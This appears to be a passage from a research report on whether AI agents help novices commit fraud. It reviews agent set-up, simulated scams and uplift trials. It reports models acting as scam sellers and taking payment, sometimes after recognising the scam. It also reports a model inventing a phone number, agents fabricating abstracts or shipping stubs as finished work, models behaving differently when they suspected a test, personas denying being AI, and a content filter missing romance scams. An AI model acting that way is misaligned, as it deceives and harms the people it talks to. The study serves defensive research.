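Coding agents, which can read and edit files and run programs, removed more of the work by writing scaffold code themselves. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 workshop where 37 specialists who maintain a database of gene functions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. More than half completed all four exercises in four hours, including one in which they had the agent write a program. Nine went beyond the exercises and built new models of biological pathways.

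The organisers had installed the agent on a shared server, paid for it through a single account, prepared the connectors and provided an instructor. Several participants said that IT rules at their institutions would have stopped them from installing it themselves. The workshop is good evidence that people need little technical skill to direct an agent someone else has set up, but weak evidence that they could set one up alone.

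Coding agents can also help with installation problems. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) analysed 25 runs in which people and agents worked together to reproduce research results. The agents met 122 practical obstacles, 74 of them during set-up, and they usually helped by repairing the local installation. The New Atlas writer had to copy each error message into ChatGPT, but a coding agent can read the message itself, try a repair and run the program again.

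Users can share procedures as well as software through skills, which are sets of instructions for one kind of task, often with a small tool, that an agent loads when needed. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes ClawHub, a site where anyone with an account on the code-sharing platform GitHub can publish a skill and any user of a compatible agent can download it. Agents can also add skills to themselves. One capable person can therefore write down a working procedure that thousands of others use without understanding it. Users of criminal forums have begun to ask for skills too.

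### Ready-made personal agents

OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, combined these parts. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can work with models from several companies. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) attributes its rapid adoption to convenience and low set-up cost, and notes that by May 2026 more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub, similar to bookmarking it. Far fewer people were running it. In mid-March, the security company SecurityScorecard found 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*.

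Setting up OpenClaw was easy by programmers' standards. Codecademy's *Open Claw Tutorial* describes one typed command followed by a series of on-screen questions, but it assumes that readers are comfortable with a terminal and have already installed a piece of developer software. Many people did not try to install it themselves. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that one Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters so that the technology company's engineers could install OpenClaw on their laptops.

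Others paid for help with installation. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China* (2026) lists prices of about 300 yuan ($43) for remote installation and 500 yuan for a visit, with some sessions costing 1,000 yuan. One installer, who received several orders a day, had no technical background. Tencent Cloud's *OpenClaw is a hit; on-site installation, priced at 500 yuan per session* gives the length of a visit as under two hours.

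Packaged products soon competed with this paid help. Five large cloud providers offered one-click versions within weeks, according to China Innovation Watch (2026). Caixin Global's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026) reports that Tencent had already tested its own packaged agent on more than 2,000 non-technical employees. Y Combinator's *Klaus* page advertised a start-up's hosted copy that took only minutes to set up. The market for hacking tools also moved from paid help to finished services, but it took far longer.

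In August 2026 OpenClaw released a version with a guided installer. The installer looks for AI subscriptions, account keys and models already on the computer, checks that the chosen model responds, and leaves most other settings to be configured in a conversation with the agent. The release notes, *v2026.8.1*, list well over a hundred fixes to installation and first use, which suggests that set-up had been going wrong in many ways. By then many people no longer needed OpenClaw. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* attributes its declining popularity to the arrival of similar agents, such as ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Scout, in products that people already pay for.

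The right-hand column of the table below is a judgement based on these accounts.

| Stage | What the user still had to do | Reported time or price | Who could manage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loops, 2023 | Install developer tools, open a paid model account, restart failed runs | About $0.50 for a day of light use | Generalist |
| Frameworks | Write the program that joins the parts | No good figures | Specialist |
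| Connectors, from late 2024 | Edit settings files | No good figures | Generalist |
| Preinstalled coding agent, 2026 | Describe the task and check the result | Four exercises in four hours | Ordinary user with an instructor |
| OpenClaw, early 2026 | Type one command and answer questions | Under two hours and about $70 with a paid installer | Generalist, or ordinary user with paid help |
| Hosted agents and guided installers, 2026 | Sign in and choose what the agent can access | Minutes, by a vendor's account | Ordinary user |

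Nobody seems to have timed comparable groups of people at each stage, and vendors and enthusiasts tend to underestimate how hard their products are to use. The error can be large. *VERA* (2026), which tested different software, found that only five of nine people could start an AI evaluation from a web form without help at the first attempt, yet participants rated the ease of doing this alone at an average of 4.11 out of 5.

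### What scaffolding still adds

Agents became easier to set up partly because developers packaged scaffolds for people who could not build their own. Models also took over some of what scaffolds used to do, such as planning, keeping track of progress and recovering from errors. Improvement in the models may matter more for the difficulty argument, because a model that needs little scaffolding lets people attempt tasks that no packaged scaffold covers.

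Researchers can estimate how much of an agent's ability comes from the model by running the same model in different scaffolds. If a simple scaffold does about as well as an elaborate one, most of the ability comes from the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the best available scaffolds with a minimal one on software tasks. The best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, and the gap then appeared to narrow. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the test had become too easy, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

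Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten open-weight models from two families in a minimal scaffold and in OpenCode, a full commercial-style scaffold. On bug fixing, OpenCode's advantage shrank to almost nothing for the strongest models. On open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program from scratch, only the strongest models gained consistently from it. Two other papers collected results from earlier tests: *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which argues that scaffolds distort comparisons between models. Each row of the table gives the gap between two scaffolds, which in the rows from Hu and colleagues is OpenCode's lead over the minimal scaffold.

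| Source | Task | Model | Gap between scaffolds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* | Bug fixing | o4-mini | Nearly 48 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* | Bug fixing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Bug fixing | GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Bug fixing | Qwen3-Max | 6.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Bug fixing | Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 |
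| Hu and colleagues | Bug fixing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Writing whole programs | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Writing whole programs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.3 |

The two largest gaps come from tests that compared a scaffold made for coding with a general-purpose one, so they partly reflect the use of a scaffold unsuited to the task. Those tests also used models from 2025. Other tests from 2026 suggest that scaffolds now matter less for success on well-defined tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer tasks in their own developers' scaffolds than in a minimal one, and at higher cost, although they finished sooner.

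Adding features to a scaffold can even make an agent worse. One company cut its agent's tools from 15 to two, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Hu and colleagues found that automatically shortening an agent's record of its earlier work lowered scores by four to five points, because it discarded details the model later needed. So someone who installs a simple scaffold may lose little by not knowing how to build a complicated one.

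The choice of scaffold still has a large effect on cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that success rates differed by up to eight points between scaffolds, but the amount of text the model processed per solved task, which largely determines cost, differed 40-fold. It is hard to know in advance which scaffold will be cheap. That paper criticises OpenCode for turns in which the agent does nothing, but *BankerToolBench* (2026) found OpenCode consistently faster and cheaper than two rivals on investment-banking tasks.

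Nearly all of this evidence concerns software, and none of it involves weeks of conversation with a stranger. A long fraud is probably more like writing a whole program than fixing a bug, because it has many parts and no fixed procedure. If so, a well-designed scaffold would still give skilled operators an advantage, as it apparently did for the most dangerous hacker whose account Guru and colleagues scored. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a single agent that spent 20 minutes and $9 producing a broken computer game, while the same model in a scaffold with several agents spent six hours and $200 producing a working one.

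### What is still difficult

An agent that starts successfully may still fail later. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. Real agents correct some of their errors, and the length of the tasks they can complete is growing quickly, but long unsupervised runs remain much less reliable than short ones.

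Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, provide the largest body of evidence on what goes wrong for users. They used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts from early 2026 by people who had used OpenClaw or tried to. Each label recorded something the writer cared about, such as cost or reliability, and whether the agent had provided it. The agent had provided what the writer wanted in 76% of posts about saving time, 35% of posts about money and usage limits, and 29% of posts about the effort of supervising it. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and one person can write many posts, so the comparison between topics is more useful than the percentages themselves.

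Failures can be hard to notice. One user complained that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", meaning they delivered an empty placeholder as finished work. At the gene-database workshop, a connection to a library of scientific papers sometimes failed without warning, and the agent invented plausible abstracts to replace the missing ones. The participants were all specialists, and many noticed that these abstracts were not real, but many also mistook harmless error messages for serious ones. Expertise in the task may partly make up for a lack of technical knowledge, but someone with neither may not realise that an agent has failed.

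Costs can also build up unnoticed. One OpenClaw user was paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes a complaint that the best models cost hundreds of yuan a day. Failed runs tend to cost more than successful ones, because a failing agent often keeps going. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

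These problems affect the three levels of operator differently. Ordinary users can now start an agent, but they do best with narrow tasks whose results they can check at a glance, such as alerts about important emails. Generalists can connect more services, but they have to manage the accounts and passwords the agent uses and repair it when an update breaks something. Users complained through July 2026 that OpenClaw sometimes would not start after an update. Specialists mainly still have to make long runs reliable and affordable, though better models make this easier.

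### Whether criminals benefit

Criminals can install the same software as anyone else, but it helps them more with some steps than others. The agents that are easiest to set up are also the most closely supervised. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) notes that the commercial assistants most similar to its own run only inside their makers' services. Anyone can use OpenClaw, but the simplest way to set it up is to reuse a subscription from a company that can cut the user off.

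Running an open-weight model at home avoids this supervision, and OpenClaw's August 2026 release automates much of the setup. But the models that fit on an ordinary home computer are considerably weaker than the best hosted ones, and it is unclear how much a good scaffold can make up for this. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which tests scaffolds on very small models, describes the evidence on how a scaffold's effect varies with model size as contested.

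Detection is a more lasting difference between legitimate and criminal use. A business that connects an agent to its email can expect the connection to keep working, because the email provider wants it to. Messaging platforms and banks try to find and block a fraudster's accounts, so a criminal agent needs repeated repair after its first successful run. No public installer does this, so someone has to notice the blocks and respond to them. That puts the agent beyond most ordinary users, even when installing it takes five minutes. The need for upkeep also gives sellers the same reason to run agents as a service that they had with earlier criminal tools.

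Less skilled criminals would also face the risks that worry other users. Researchers had found more than 40,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet by March 2026, according to China Innovation Watch. Kraishan found that 4.2% of the connectors with more than one version had switched to a different host while keeping the same name, a change that the protocol does not show to users. A fraudster who built an agent from strangers' components could lose the proceeds to one of those strangers, as some users of early phishing kits did.

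Easier set-up probably helps fraudsters most with tasks that resemble ordinary business use, such as planning, translating and drafting messages. It helps least where they must keep accounts open or move money. Its larger effect may be on sellers of criminal tools, who can start from free, well-maintained agent software and concentrate on the parts that legitimate developers do not provide.

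## How well agents run scams in experiments, and at what cost

Conversation takes up most of the labour in a romance scam, and it is what language models do best. Researchers have tested how far models can take over this work in a simulated marketplace scam, a simulated romance scam and a week-long trial with human volunteers. In every case the researchers wrote the instructions and built the software themselves. The results therefore measure what models can and will do once a capable person has set them up, not what a novice could assemble.

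### The work that agents would replace

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff did outreach and trust-building. The researchers reconstructed the division's structure from insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing data confirmed by personnel staff. The proportions may differ elsewhere.

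Software that took over all the scripted chat in that division would replace about 260 jobs. About 40 people would still have to extract the money, launder it, run the technical systems and oversee the operation. A lone fraudster with the same software would have to do that work or pay others to do it.

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes a man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar who chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. He used software built on American AI models, so some of this work was already automated.

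Much of the remaining human work is copying and pasting. Gressel and colleagues asked about AI in 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, and every interviewee said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. The experiments test whether a model can do the rest of the job without a person choosing and sending each reply.

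### Phone agents and what followed

The first experiments with automated scams used phone calls. In 2024 Fang, Bowman and Kang built voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study from the security company F-Secure, lists some later work. In 2025 Badhe showed that an agent could conduct full scam calls even though models refuse some such requests. The Social Engineering Village at DEF CON, a hacking conference, now regularly runs an AI version of its phone-deception contest.

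AI companies have also tested persuasion directly. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and another plays a person who has just received $100. The score depends on how often the second model pays and how much. Because the first model is told that it is a con artist, the test mainly measures skill and gives little indication of whether a model would take part in a realistic scam.

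Britain's AI Security Institute tested 14 models as advisers to a human fraudster in about 20,000 evaluations, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). The institute rated 88.5% of responses low on actionability, meaning they gave a fraudster little to act on. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails.

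This result is compatible with much higher success rates in simulated scams, because explaining how to run a fraud is a different task from holding one side of a conversation. Holding the conversation requires no specialist knowledge if somebody else has planned the scam.

### A seller who never delivers

Squire chose a simple scam common on buy-and-sell sites, in which a seller offers an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models played the seller, asking for a fee of $70 or an initial payment of $35. The instructions described the seller's aim without calling it a scam, and Squire did not try to get round the models' safeguards.

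Each model had 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, for 1,200 in total. The credulous buyer needed only somewhere to send the money. The progressive buyer also wanted prompt delivery and consistent terms, and the cautious buyer wanted some reassurance, such as paying half on delivery. The guarded buyer would pay only with some sign that the seller was an identifiable person. The same model played both buyer and seller.

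In 737 conversations (61%), the buyer paid in advance, usually by the third turn. A human coder who did not know which model was which agreed with the automated outcome labels in 92 of 100 sampled conversations, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result.

| Model | Weights | Refused or warned the buyer (of 120) | Buyer paid (of 120) | Guarded buyer paid (of 30) | Cost per payment, both sides |
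|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 1 | 104 | 15 | 0.1 cents |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0 | 102 | 12 | 0.4 cents |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 13 | 99 | 19 | 3.8 cents |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Open | 0 | 92 | 3 | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 0 | 90 | 0 | 5.4 cents |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | 0 | 89 | 1 | 0.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0 | 78 | 0 | 2.6 cents |
| Muse Spark | Open | 55 | 58 | 0 | 3.4 cents |
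| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 7 | 25 | 0 | 13.3 cents |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 | None paid |

Buyers paid in 76% of conversations with the six open-weight models and 40% of those with the four closed ones. The closed models varied widely. Grok refused every time, while GPT took money from all 90 of the less suspicious buyers. Giving GPT more time to reason did not change this. In 40 further conversations, all 30 of the less suspicious buyers paid and none of the ten guarded ones did.

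Refusal rates alone are misleading, because Opus, Sonnet and GPT refused about equally often but Opus took money far less often. Sellers refused or warned the buyer in 196 conversations, but the buyer kept the money in 463. In 188 of the conversations without a refusal or warning, the seller stayed in role but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. Opus did this in 88 conversations, often while openly declining to follow the script. Sonnet and GPT did it mainly when the guarded buyer objected, with no visible sign that they had noticed anything wrong.

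Models sometimes continue a scam after noticing it. In 472 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid. Some sellers reasoned that they personally intended to deliver the furniture, which did not exist. Others treated the exchange as harmless role-play. In Squire's analysis, the models judged their own honesty when they should have considered the risk to the buyer.

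### One model on both sides

The 61% figure can't be used to estimate how many real people would pay, because the buyers' instructions told them what would persuade them, and three of the four types of buyer wanted something the seller could easily offer. Those three types paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller played along. This is good evidence that the models would play the seller and could do so coherently, but weak evidence that they were skilled at persuasion.

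Using one model as both seller and buyer also makes it impossible to tell whether a scam worked because the seller was skilful or because the buyer was gullible. If a developer trained the model to be more suspicious of strangers, it would pay less often as a buyer, and so would look safer as a seller even if its selling behaviour had not changed. Squire suggests having one fixed model play all the buyers, but has not yet run that version.

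Models differ in how easily they are deceived. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested AI agents that browse and buy on the web. When a site diverted payment to a personal account or another channel outside its checkout, the agent was deceived in 10% to 39% of cases, depending on which of six models it used. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was deceived most often. It also received the most payments in Squire's test, so part of its high score as a seller may be due to its weakness as a buyer.

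Some buyers also behaved in ways a human would not. Muse, playing the seller, often stepped out of its role to warn the buyer about the scam. In 35 conversations, the buyer, also played by Muse, reasoned that the warning might be a prompt injection, a message planted to hijack an AI's instructions. In three conversations, the seller resumed the scam after warning the buyer, and the buyer paid.

The guarded buyer was a better test, but an imperfect one. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer and received payment in all 16. Neither side could make calls in the simulation, so the buyer couldn't check the number by calling it, as a real buyer could have.

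Not all the errors raise the payment rate. In 90 of the 934 conversations where Squire could read the seller's reasoning, the seller suspected a test. Most of these cases involved Opus or Kimi, and suspicious models were more likely to decline. Some models might therefore be more willing in real use than in the experiment.

### AI and human operators with real people

Gressel and colleagues recruited human volunteers instead of simulating victims. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted with a person and an AI agent for seven days, believing both were human. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. The researchers told participants about the deception after the study.

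Of the 32 people enrolled, ten withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis. Participants rated their overall trust in the AI partner higher than in the human one (p = 0.007). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such trials. The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. It also scored higher on two narrower measures, reliability and online trust, but those differences were not statistically significant.

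On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, in place of the fake investment platform in a real scam. About ten participants (46%) installed the AI's app and about four (18%) installed the human's. The sample is so small that the gap would be statistically significant on an exact test for paired results only if all four people who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may have affected the result.

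The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and took part as part of their job. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas, so the AI's advantage over them could be much smaller. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are old by late-2026 standards, and most participants were probably better at spotting online deception than typical victims.

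The trial began after the stage when many real targets drop out. Participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas most people who get a message from a stranger can ignore it. The results are therefore most relevant to the trust-building stage. The trial was also much shorter than many romance scams, and installing a free app is a far smaller commitment than sending money.

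After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, saying that participants reinterpreted oddities they had previously excused. But random guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the AI evidently left noticeable clues. People who know that a new online friend could be a machine may be harder to deceive than these participants.

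### A romance scam from first contact to bank details

Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested a longer sequence of tasks in *Cheap Date?*, for which they built a synthetic online environment with a dating site, a social network and an email service. They ran each of 19 models through it ten times. A run succeeded if the agent sent the target an email that requested a bank transfer and included payment details. Human reviewers checked the system's judgements about which tasks the agents had completed.

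Agents succeeded in 21 of the 190 runs (11%), all with open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). Closed frontier models generally stopped earlier, and some smaller models were not capable enough to complete the sequence. Medium-sized open-weight models sometimes complied and completed it.

The researchers had programmed the targets to comply, so no run failed because a target became suspicious. The success rate was low because the models refused or could not complete the tasks. The average also combines models with different success rates, and a fraudster would use the best one. No model could succeed more than ten times, so at least three models account for the 21 successes.

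The researchers did not adapt their set-up to each model or try to defeat safeguards. A determined specialist would do both, so the 11% probably understates what such a person could achieve. But the targets were compliant, which pushes the figure up, because a real target might stop replying, ask for a video call or report the account.

### Why the frontier models behaved differently

Both simulations date from the last two months of 2026, but their results for closed frontier models appear to conflict. GPT and Sonnet took money in most conversations in Squire's test, while no closed model got as far as asking for a bank transfer in the test by Francis and colleagues.

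The tasks account for much of the difference. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a study of ways to engage with scammers, classifies scams by how much interaction they need before the fraudster gets paid. Squire's scam needs only a few messages, and most people who ask for a delivery fee are honest, so a model can follow the instructions without producing anything that looks unusual. An agent running a romance scam has to create a false relationship and then ask for a bank transfer, which is hard to mistake for ordinary behaviour. The longer sequence also gives the model more opportunities to detect the scam or fail for other reasons.

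The wording of the instructions probably matters as well. Squire's instructions described an ordinary sale in neutral language, and some models accepted that description even when their reasoning included doubts. More of them might have refused if the instructions had made the deception explicit. That would fit the AI Security Institute's tests, in which requests for help with fraud got mostly unhelpful answers.

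The choice of models also has a large effect on the results. Closed models in Squire's test got between 0 and 90 payments, so safeguards would have looked effective in a sample with more models like Grok and ineffective in one with more like GPT. None of the closed models got money from the guarded buyer, while five of the six open-weight models did at least once.

Safeguards seem to work best when the request for money is part of the task. Gressel and colleagues used closed models for a week of trust-building, and the models did not refuse. In a separate test, they asked three commercial models, each playing the agent's human persona, whether they were AI, and none admitted it in any trial. Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, flagged 98% of simulated tax scams but correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. Most messages in such a conversation are friendly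 and harmless, so a filter that checks them one at a time finds little to flag.

This limits how much refusals protect people. Senior staff in the compounds already handle getting money from victims, so a model that refuses to ask for a transfer could still do much of the work of the other 87%. Providers would need to detect scams from patterns across many conversations or accounts, as some of their monitoring teams already try to do.

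### What the conversations cost

Squire's 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each and 2.5 cents per payment. That includes running both the buyer and the seller, while a real fraudster would pay only for the seller. At 1.5 cents per conversation, a single $35 payment would cover about 2,300 conversations, so a fraudster could recover the model costs even if almost everyone refused to pay.

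The romance scam cost more because it involved more steps. Successful runs with open-weight models cost about $0.20 on average, and EconoTimes reports a separate average of about $0.30 per run. If the $0.30 average applies to all 190 runs, the total was about $57, or $2.71 per success. Someone who used only the most reliable models would pay less per success. These figures cover only the models, not accounts, equipment or the operator's time.

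Francis and colleagues estimate that capable open-weight models would cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. If an agent costs $0.20 to $0.30 per target, that saving implies that people would cost more than $2 to $3 to take one target through the same sequence. The actual figure depends on how much workers cost and how many targets each one handles. The table illustrates this by comparing a hypothetical worker who costs $600 a month with an agent at $0.30 per target.

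| Targets per worker per month (invented) | Labour cost per target | Agent cost per target | Saving from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $3.00 | $0.30 | 90% |
| 1,000 | $0.60 | $0.30 | 50% |
| 2,000 | $0.30 | $0.30 | None |

The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said the opposite, that cost was the main barrier to automation because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to models. Both claims could be true, because the interviews ended in 2025 and the syndicates mostly used commercial models, whereas the 90% estimate is for open-weight models in late 2026. Trafficked workers are also unusually cheap, and they handle many conversations at once.

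The length of real scams makes their cost more uncertain. Each time a model replies, it normally has to process the earlier conversation or a summary of it, so months of daily messages would cost more than a short simulated sequence. But most targets drop out early and cost very little. The worker in Kinetz's investigation targeted 50,000 people in a month. Running a full simulated romance sequence for each of them would cost about $15,000, while conversations as short as Squire's would cost less than $200 in total with any of the four cheapest models. The true cost of a romance scam on that scale probably lies between the two, and closer to the lower figure if the agent drops unpromising targets as quickly as human scammers do.

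Saving money is only one reason to automate. Gressel and colleagues point out that agents can work in many languages and need no building that police could raid, so a syndicate might adopt them even if they saved little money. An individual fraudster has more to gain, because without agents that person must hold every conversation and has time for only so many.

### What the researchers supplied

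None of these experiments tested a complete fraud, and each relied on skills that many would-be fraudsters lack.

| Experiment | What the researchers set up | Steps it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squire | Instructions, payment details and software to run the chat | Conversation and request for payment | Real listings, accounts and money |
| Francis and colleagues | Agents and a synthetic dating site, social network and email service | First contact to request for payment | Account bans, suspicious targets and money |
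| Gressel and colleagues | A purpose-built agent, a plan for each day and willing participants | Trust-building and a harmless request | Finding targets, fake platforms and money |

The amount of work varied considerably. Squire's seller needed only a short set of instructions, and the software that ran the chat was mostly an existing test framework. This suggests that a short scam needs very little scaffolding and that a generalist could probably reproduce the conversation. To run the scam on a real marketplace, the fraudster would still have to connect the agent to the site and would need a listing, an account that the site did not remove and a way to receive the money.

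Gressel and colleagues had to do much more. A model connected directly to a messaging app would have been easy to detect because it replied instantly in long, polished messages, and it would never have started a conversation. They wrote software to control the timing and style of messages, summarise earlier conversations and decide when to contact a silent participant. This was specialist work in 2025, but some of these features, such as memory and scheduled activity, are now standard in agent products, so a similar system would take less skill to build today.

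The romance-scam simulation came closest to a full workflow, but it included no attempts to stop the agents. The researchers suggest that future tests add account bans, less compliant targets, longer interactions, and set-ups in which people and agents share the work.

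## Whether AI gets novices further in controlled trials

Measuring how much AI helps novices requires comparing novices who have it with novices who do not. The scam experiments did not do this, and no published trial seems to have done it for fraud. Researchers have run such trials for hacking and laboratory biology. Hacking is the closer comparison to fraud because nearly all of the work happens on a computer.

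### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues reported the results in May 2026 in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted exercises in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half had access to AI.

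The researchers grouped participants into skill tiers, from novices to people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The AI group used chatbots, not agents. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work through three attack chains. Each chain was a series of questions leading to a complete attack on a practice system.

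On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either. The true speed-up could be larger if AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, because the finishers with AI would then be less able on average than those without it.

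Models refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. Guardrails therefore repeatedly delayed about one in five people in the AI group. These novices used supervised commercial models, and novices using models without guardrails might have gained more.

### What 157 participants could reveal

A trial of this size can detect only large effects. Suppose half of the participants were novices and all of them attempted the easiest chain, so that about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true gain were around 30 percentage points. If AI raised the completion rate from 20% to 38%, the trial would find a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

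Comparing the gains of novices and technical participants is harder still, because both are uncertain. On the same assumptions, chance alone would often produce a 13-point gap between them, and the trial could reliably detect only a true gap of about 40 points or more. The finding that novices gained more is therefore only suggestive.

The harder chains had a different problem. Almost everyone failed them, so they could not show much uplift. Even if none of the 78 or so people with AI had finished, the true success rate could have been almost 4%. That would be a small risk if a few dozen people tried, but a considerable one if many thousands did.

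A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. It also recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

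Other researchers worry more about false alarms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. In the example above, a trial using that threshold would detect the 18-point gain only about 15% of the time. The stricter threshold makes sense for claims that AI improves people's work, but a safety trial with so few people would miss most of the effects worth knowing about.

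### The same challenges with an agent

RAND's researchers soon repeated the exercises with Claude Code in place of the human participants, running it on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

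The retest used models available in April 2026, so the trial's finding about the harder chains was out of date before RAND published it in May. The main change was probably the move from chatbots to agents. Better models also helped, but the retest cannot separate the two effects.

The researchers ran the agent themselves, so the retest does not show what share of novices would succeed. They acknowledge that some non-technical people may still find installing it daunting. One model also used progress that another model had left on a target, which saved time and money. More importantly, nobody was defending the practice systems, whereas platforms and banks try to block fraudsters.

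### Help with starting and help with finishing

In the human trial, novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the task. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of beginners in hacking competitions, similarly found that agents helped novices get started by giving them a structured introduction to the work.

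Onboarding help mainly increases the number of people who try fraud, while execution help increases the share who succeed. If the last steps of a fraud remain as hard as before, better onboarding would mostly produce more attempts.

Biology trials show a similar difference between planning and doing. AISI found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virus-recovery experiment, compared with people using only the internet. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, 54% of the AI group would have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another study, in which AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer.

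Novices gained much less from AI when they had to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, far too few to show which group did better. AI seemed to help modestly with intermediate steps.

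Most of the conversation in a fraud is text, so it resembles the computer-based tasks on which novices gained a lot. Moving a victim's money is more like the laboratory work, because it depends on institutions and other people as well as on good instructions. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that novices could gain a lot on the early steps of a fraud without gaining much on the last ones.

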